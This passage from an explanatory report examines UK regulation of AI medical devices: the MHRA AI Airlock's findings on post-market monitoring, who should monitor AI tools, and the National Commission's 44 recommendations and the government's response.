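Phase 2 showed how difficult such thresholds are to set. Octopath, whose software examines tissue slides for cancer, took part only in the workshops. It presented a model whose sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week. Octopath attributed the variation to changes in the patient population, but chance may also explain it. If there were 30 cancers in a week and the true sensitivity stayed at 91%, chance alone could plausibly produce weekly results from about 83% to 100%.

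Eye2Gene, the software for inherited eye diseases, has even fewer cases to learn from, and genetic tests often cannot confirm whether its results are right. But a product with very many users could show a statistically significant change that makes no difference to patients. The MHRA therefore recommended that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

Participants at the workshop of 11 February 2026 wanted monitoring to go beyond overall accuracy and detect differences between patient groups, such as the possible weakness on darker skin that DeepX AI hoped to correct. They agreed that manufacturers should design their monitoring and choose their warning signs before a product goes into use.

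They also doubted that clinicians would keep checking AI output carefully for years. NHS England's Safe Summarisation lets clinicians edit and rate its summaries of patient records, but they may check less thoroughly as they come to trust the tool. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how often they give feedback. Shorter reviews might mean less care, but they might also mean better summaries or more practised clinicians.

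These were expert opinions, and the workshop did not test any of the proposed warning signs. The evidence from the phase 2 products has a different weakness. The participants did all the virtual and real-world tests, and the analysis, themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

### What phase 3 sets out to test

The first wave of phase 3 covers monitoring and oversight. The MHRA has invited academics and developers of related solutions to apply for it alongside device manufacturers, so a university with a new way of detecting drift could take part. The agency plans longer and more ambitious tests than before, and wants them to produce tangible outputs.

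Phase 2 did not settle which aspects of an AI system's behaviour to monitor, how often to monitor them, or which signals indicate a meaningful change. A longer project could compare a dashboard's early warnings with patients' eventual diagnoses to find out whether the warnings predict missed disease and how many are false alarms.

### Who should do the monitoring

Part 4A places duties on manufacturers, their UK representatives, approved bodies and the government, but not on hospitals. A manufacturer must describe its device's performance accurately using data that the rules do not require hospitals to provide. It can ask for access to the data in its contracts, but a small company may have little bargaining power with a large NHS trust.

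There are still good reasons to make manufacturers responsible. They understand the model, and they can compare results across hospitals and fix the software. If hospitals had to find the faults, manufacturers would have less reason to look for them. But manufacturers have a commercial interest in favourable results, and they choose their own thresholds.

Hospitals are better placed to notice local changes because they know when they install a scanner and hold the later diagnoses that show whether the AI was right. But they often lack the staff and systems to use this information. In Future Medicine's *The Next Frontier of Medical AI*, staff of Newton's Tree questioned how an NHS organisation could fund data quality monitoring for AI when it does no such monitoring for anything else. Each hospital would also have to duplicate others' work, and would have too few cases of its own to detect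 a change quickly.

Robin Carpenter, the company's head of AI governance and policy, described an exercise in which groups representing vendors and hospitals responded to an imaginary AI failure. The groups turned on each other because nobody had defined who was responsible for what. Participants in the February workshop saw a similar problem with keeping services running when an AI system fails, because NHS safety standards place strong duties on the organisation using the product, while device law concentrates on the manufacturer.

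A shared monitoring service could save hospitals and small manufacturers from having to build their own systems. Newton's Tree, which sells such a service, argues in Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* that proactive monitoring should be a foundational requirement for digital health. The argument may be right despite this commercial interest, but the Leeds pilot is weak evidence for requiring monitoring of everyone. Regulators could also use a shared service to watch for problems across many products, though the MHRA would need staff to follow up on them.

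Continuous monitoring can catch changes that are too sudden or too gradual for a scheduled audit, but it also creates work. If a small firm checked three measures every week at 20 hospitals, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have to investigate about three false alarms a week and pay to connect to 20 hospital computer systems. A large company can spread that cost over many products, so a blanket requirement for continuous monitoring could drive small firms out of the market.

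Part 4A does not require live monitoring, and periodic checks are probably enough for many low-risk products. A cheaper first step would be for hospitals to tell manufacturers before replacing scanners, and for both to test the AI on a sample of new images before relying on it. In the invented example, this could reveal the problem within weeks. To catch slower changes, such as a gradual shift in the patient population, someone would still have to compare the AI's results with later diagnoses. In its pilot report, the MHRA suggested guidance on who should be responsible for monitoring in different settings.

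## The National Commission and the government's response

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025 to advise on a new framework for AI devices. The Commission was independent but non-statutory, so it had no legal powers and the MHRA did not have to follow its advice. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October.

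The MHRA hosted the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, provided its secretariat and commissioned its research, according to the Commission's research and engagement report. The Commission's members were unpaid. In the launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, promised to act on whatever the Commission recommended.

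### Members, advisers and their interests

The chair, Alastair Denniston, is a consultant ophthalmologist who heads a research centre on regulating AI in health. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page lists ten other members, two of them American. Most are academics or leaders of health organisations.

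Four working groups advised these twelve people. Tallon chaired the group for government departments and public bodies. A second group represented Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a third brought together hospitals, professional bodies, patient representatives and approved bodies. The fourth covered technology. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists its members in March 2026, who came from 31 organisations. These included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Palantir, as well as Philips and Newton's Tree, which had both taken part in the Airlock's pilot.

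A regulator needs to hear from the people who build a fast-moving technology, but many of these advisers stood to gain or lose from the result. Newton's Tree sells monitoring, which the Commission later recommended. Heidi AI sells a note-taking tool, and the MHRA wanted early advice on note-taking, among other subjects. Approved bodies could earn more fees if more software needed assessment.

Some members of the Commission had connections to AI companies or to its research partner. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the technology group, holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind and is chief scientist at Trent AI. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that served as the Commission's research partner. The final report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), has an annex for declarations of interest.

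The MHRA's press release for the final report, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), ends with supportive comments from nine organisations, six of which had representatives on the working groups. These connections affect how much weight the public reactions deserve, though they don't show that anyone steered a recommendation.

### The evidence

The call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses, about two thirds of them from individuals. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article on the health technology news site HTN.

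People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, and those who do may well feel more strongly about the subject than those who don't. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of opinion in the NHS or the country. It also depends on how many people from each group replied. In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), the share who disagreed ranges from 58% to 81% across groups and is highest among patients and the public.

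The large majority for reform also included many people who wanted opposite changes. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% to 37%) and healthcare providers towards "restrictive" (48% to 38%). The groups came closest to agreement on monitoring after sale, where between 61% and 68% of each group found the current rules insufficient.

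The polls are a better guide to what the public thinks. In December 2025, Ipsos polled 2,214 UK adults from a panel that it recruits by selecting addresses at random. Over a quarter did not know where the NHS uses AI. Support for AI was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for deciding which patients to see first, and it fell for every use when the question ruled out human oversight. The Health Foundation's 2025 online panel survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff also found that the public put safety and human checks ahead of speed. The polls measured attitudes to AI and priorities for regulating it, so they cannot confirm the 73%.

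The Health Foundation and Ipsos also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026, though the Commission's earlier research report gave the number as 75. Participants heard from experts, worked through examples and debated trade-offs. They put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a condition of using AI at all. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk, and they didn't want any group of patients to receive worse care because of AI. Workshops like these can show how people reason once they have learned about a subject, but 78 participants are too few to measure how common a view is.

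A smaller exercise by National Voices, a coalition of health charities, involved 26 people: young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. Those with a learning disability wanted clear proof of safety before AI played a part in high-stakes decisions. Carers worried about a two-tier service for patients with complex needs or limited access to technology.

The MHRA described all this as evidence from more than 12,000 people, gathered over a year. Most of them answered a survey. The total appears to include the 8,000 people in the Health Foundation's survey, which began in July 2025, before the Commission existed.

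The Commission's research report also draws on the AI Airlock, counting the findings of the pilot and phase 2 as one of six kinds of evidence. The report highlights the need for continuous monitoring, evidence from real use and clearer responsibilities over a device's life. The same points came up in the call for evidence and at the Commission's roundtables, so the Airlock was not the only source of these recommendations.

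### The 44 recommendations

The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation should be more proportionate, should continue throughout a product's life and should involve the whole health system. The final report has three chapters:

- "Proportionate lifecycle regulation" deals with which products the MHRA regulates, how they reach patients and how their makers may change them. It also covers sandboxes and enforcement.
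- "System-wide responsibility and safe management" divides duties between manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators.
- "Trust, transparency and predictability" covers what patients and users should know, and how developers can get early advice from regulators.

### Class I software and note-taking tools

Manufacturers place many AI products in class I themselves, so regulators know little about the products' risks and benefits. HTN reported that the Commission thought some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that deals with the known weaknesses of class I while treating low-risk products proportionately. The recommendation is more cautious than the MHRA's 2024 strategy, which said many AI products would move to a higher class.

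A clearer definition matters most for products near the boundary, such as ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and writes it up. According to MHRA guidance, such a product is not a medical device under the current rules if the manufacturer intends it solely to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Other note-taking products do qualify as devices. For products that don't, the MHRA advises users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment.

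The arguments for exempting simple tools are that a clinician is supposed to check every note and that full device regulation would be expensive. But the exemption depends on the manufacturer's intended use, and in the Airlock some of TORTUS's notes appeared to go beyond its intended use even with safeguards switched on. A similar product outside device law could do the same, and its manufacturer would have no duty under that law to monitor it or report incidents, so the hospital would have to notice the problem itself.

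The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in healthcare in England, welcomed the Commission's report in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). But it is investigating AI note-taking in hospitals because the safety implications are not fully understood. The Commission's new definition could bring more of these tools within the rules or confirm that they fall outside them.

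### Authorising changes and new products in stages

The Commission found that the current framework makes it hard to keep AI models up to date, and recommended clear ways for the MHRA to authorise changes in advance. Predetermined change control plans already offer a way to do this, and the recommendation adds political support for them, but they still need a basis in British law.

Staged authorisation is a bigger departure. Under the Commission's proposal, a new AI product would not go on sale everywhere at once. It would first go into use under close supervision, and the MHRA compared this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The proposal has three main parts:

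- Early users would include healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI safely, working in partnership with the manufacturer.
- Extra risk controls would apply during this period.
- The manufacturer would collect evidence of safety and performance in real use, which would support an application for full authorisation.

The hard part is deciding how much evidence is enough. If the MHRA wanted to be 95% confident that a tool makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 patients without such an error. Five hospitals that each used the tool on 20 patients a week would take 30 weeks to reach that number, which is quick compared with many clinical studies, but it could take years to find enough patients with a rare disease.

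The obvious objection is that the first stage would expose patients to a less-proven tool. The MHRA promoted the scheme as a way to give UK patients "world-first access" to new models, but in the Commission's own polls the public put safety before speed. A member of the public had written in response to the call for evidence that the race to be first should not motivate health technology companies, and a medical royal college had warned against putting speed of implementation ahead of safety. Both made these comments before the Commission proposed staged authorisation, but the concern applies to it.

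The Commission responds that supervision and tight limits would control the risk. In the example, if the tool actually made a serious error in 1 patient in 200, there would be a 95% chance of at least one such error among the first 600 patients, or within six weeks. The hospitals could then stop using the tool before it spread to the rest of the country, but only if someone noticed the error. A wrong drug dose may be noticed the same day, but a missed cancer could take a year to discover, by which time the product might already have full authorisation.

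The scheme's effect on patient safety also depends on what it replaces. A supervised first stage would be stricter than the self-declaration that now lets some software onto the market as class I, but it could be looser than the full assessment by an approved body that other products would otherwise need. The MHRA would have to specify how much testing a product must undergo before it is first used on a patient.

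The choice of hospitals raises another problem, because those best able to show they are ready may be large teaching hospitals with good computer systems and specialist staff. Tools that perform well there may do worse in small hospitals, and patients elsewhere would wait longer for the tools that work.

Collecting evidence from patients may also count as research, which has its own approval rules. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, said in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more clarity on when AI-related activities count as research. Without an answer, a hospital taking part in staged authorisation might not know which approvals it needs.

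The Commission also recommended wider use of sandboxes, partly to develop and test safe ways of deploying AI. This would bring sandboxes closer to patient care than the Airlock has been so far.

### Monitoring, safety information and fines

The Commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use and more regular reports on their performance. It also recommended a process for manufacturers to report when performance deteriorates, which would fill the gap in the current reporting duties for software that reads scans.

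Dixon was the most sceptical voice in the press release, despite being a member of the Commission. Dixon thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed. In response, the Commission proposes that the Department of Health and Social Care and its counterparts in the devolved nations develop a set of tools. Hospitals would use the tools to judge whether they are ready for a particular product, and would share their methods in exchange for access to other hospitals' methods. This could spare hospitals some duplicated work, but it would not pay for the staff that many of them lack.

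The public would be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. The search would be modelled on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show reported side effects of medicines. Such data are easy to misread, because a tool with 50 reports may be safer than one with five if 20 times as many hospitals use it or if its users report problems more diligently. Some healthcare professionals who answered the call for evidence did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers devices. The Commission wants to improve the scheme, and the public data will be of limited use until reporting gets better.

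Manufacturers that break the rules could face fines, which might discourage them from placing a product in too low a class or neglecting their surveillance duties, provided that the MHRA finds out. To detect such breaches, the agency would need better information or more inspections as well as the new powers.

### Shared responsibility and redress

The Commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. A contract could, for example, require a hospital to notify the manufacturer of new scanners. The Commission hoped this would keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden once a product is in use.

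Participants raised that concern in March 2026 at a roundtable on liability that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, held with 18 organisations. They thought that clinicians, and through them the NHS, often end up liable when AI goes wrong, despite having little influence over its design. Companies can reinforce this by calling their products "decision support". Patients may not know that AI was used in their care, and may struggle to prove that it caused their injury.

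In the call for evidence, 75% of patients and members of the public said the current liability framework was insufficient, while 62% of industry respondents thought existing law worked in most cases but left some gaps.

The Commission's recommendation on redress is modest by comparison. The Department of Health and Social Care would bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK to make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. The recommendation does not specify who pays. The courts may help to answer that, as may the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that was preparing a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's commentary from before the final report, the taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. An injured patient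 therefore has to claim against a person or an organisation.

### What the government has committed to

In the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each. It also promised to coordinate the work across the UK. The main commitments with dates are narrower than the acceptance of every recommendation suggests.

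| Commitment | Date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 | The final guidance, and the legal basis for change control plans |
| Consultation on which products are devices and how to classify them | 2027 | Which products will move to a higher class, and when |
| Full roadmap for carrying out the recommendations | Spring 2027 | Whether the money, staff and legislation will follow |

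Anyone can check whether the government has kept these three commitments. But all three are preparatory, and none will by itself introduce staged authorisation, fines or a public safety database. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), a set of guides published with the response, uses tentative language about the wider programme, describing what the recommendations "could" mean for patients, professionals, providers and industry.

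Some recommendations will also take longer because they need changes to the law. The MHRA can write guidance on its own authority, but a new definition of a medical device would require amending the 2002 regulations. The consultation has to come first, so self-declared class I software will probably stay under the present rules until at least 2028.

On 14 October 2026 the agency published its MHRA 2030 Strategy, which includes plans for a Centre for AI and Digital Health. Staged authorisation and continuous monitoring would give the MHRA far more evidence to examine, so the centre would help most if it brought new specialists into the agency.
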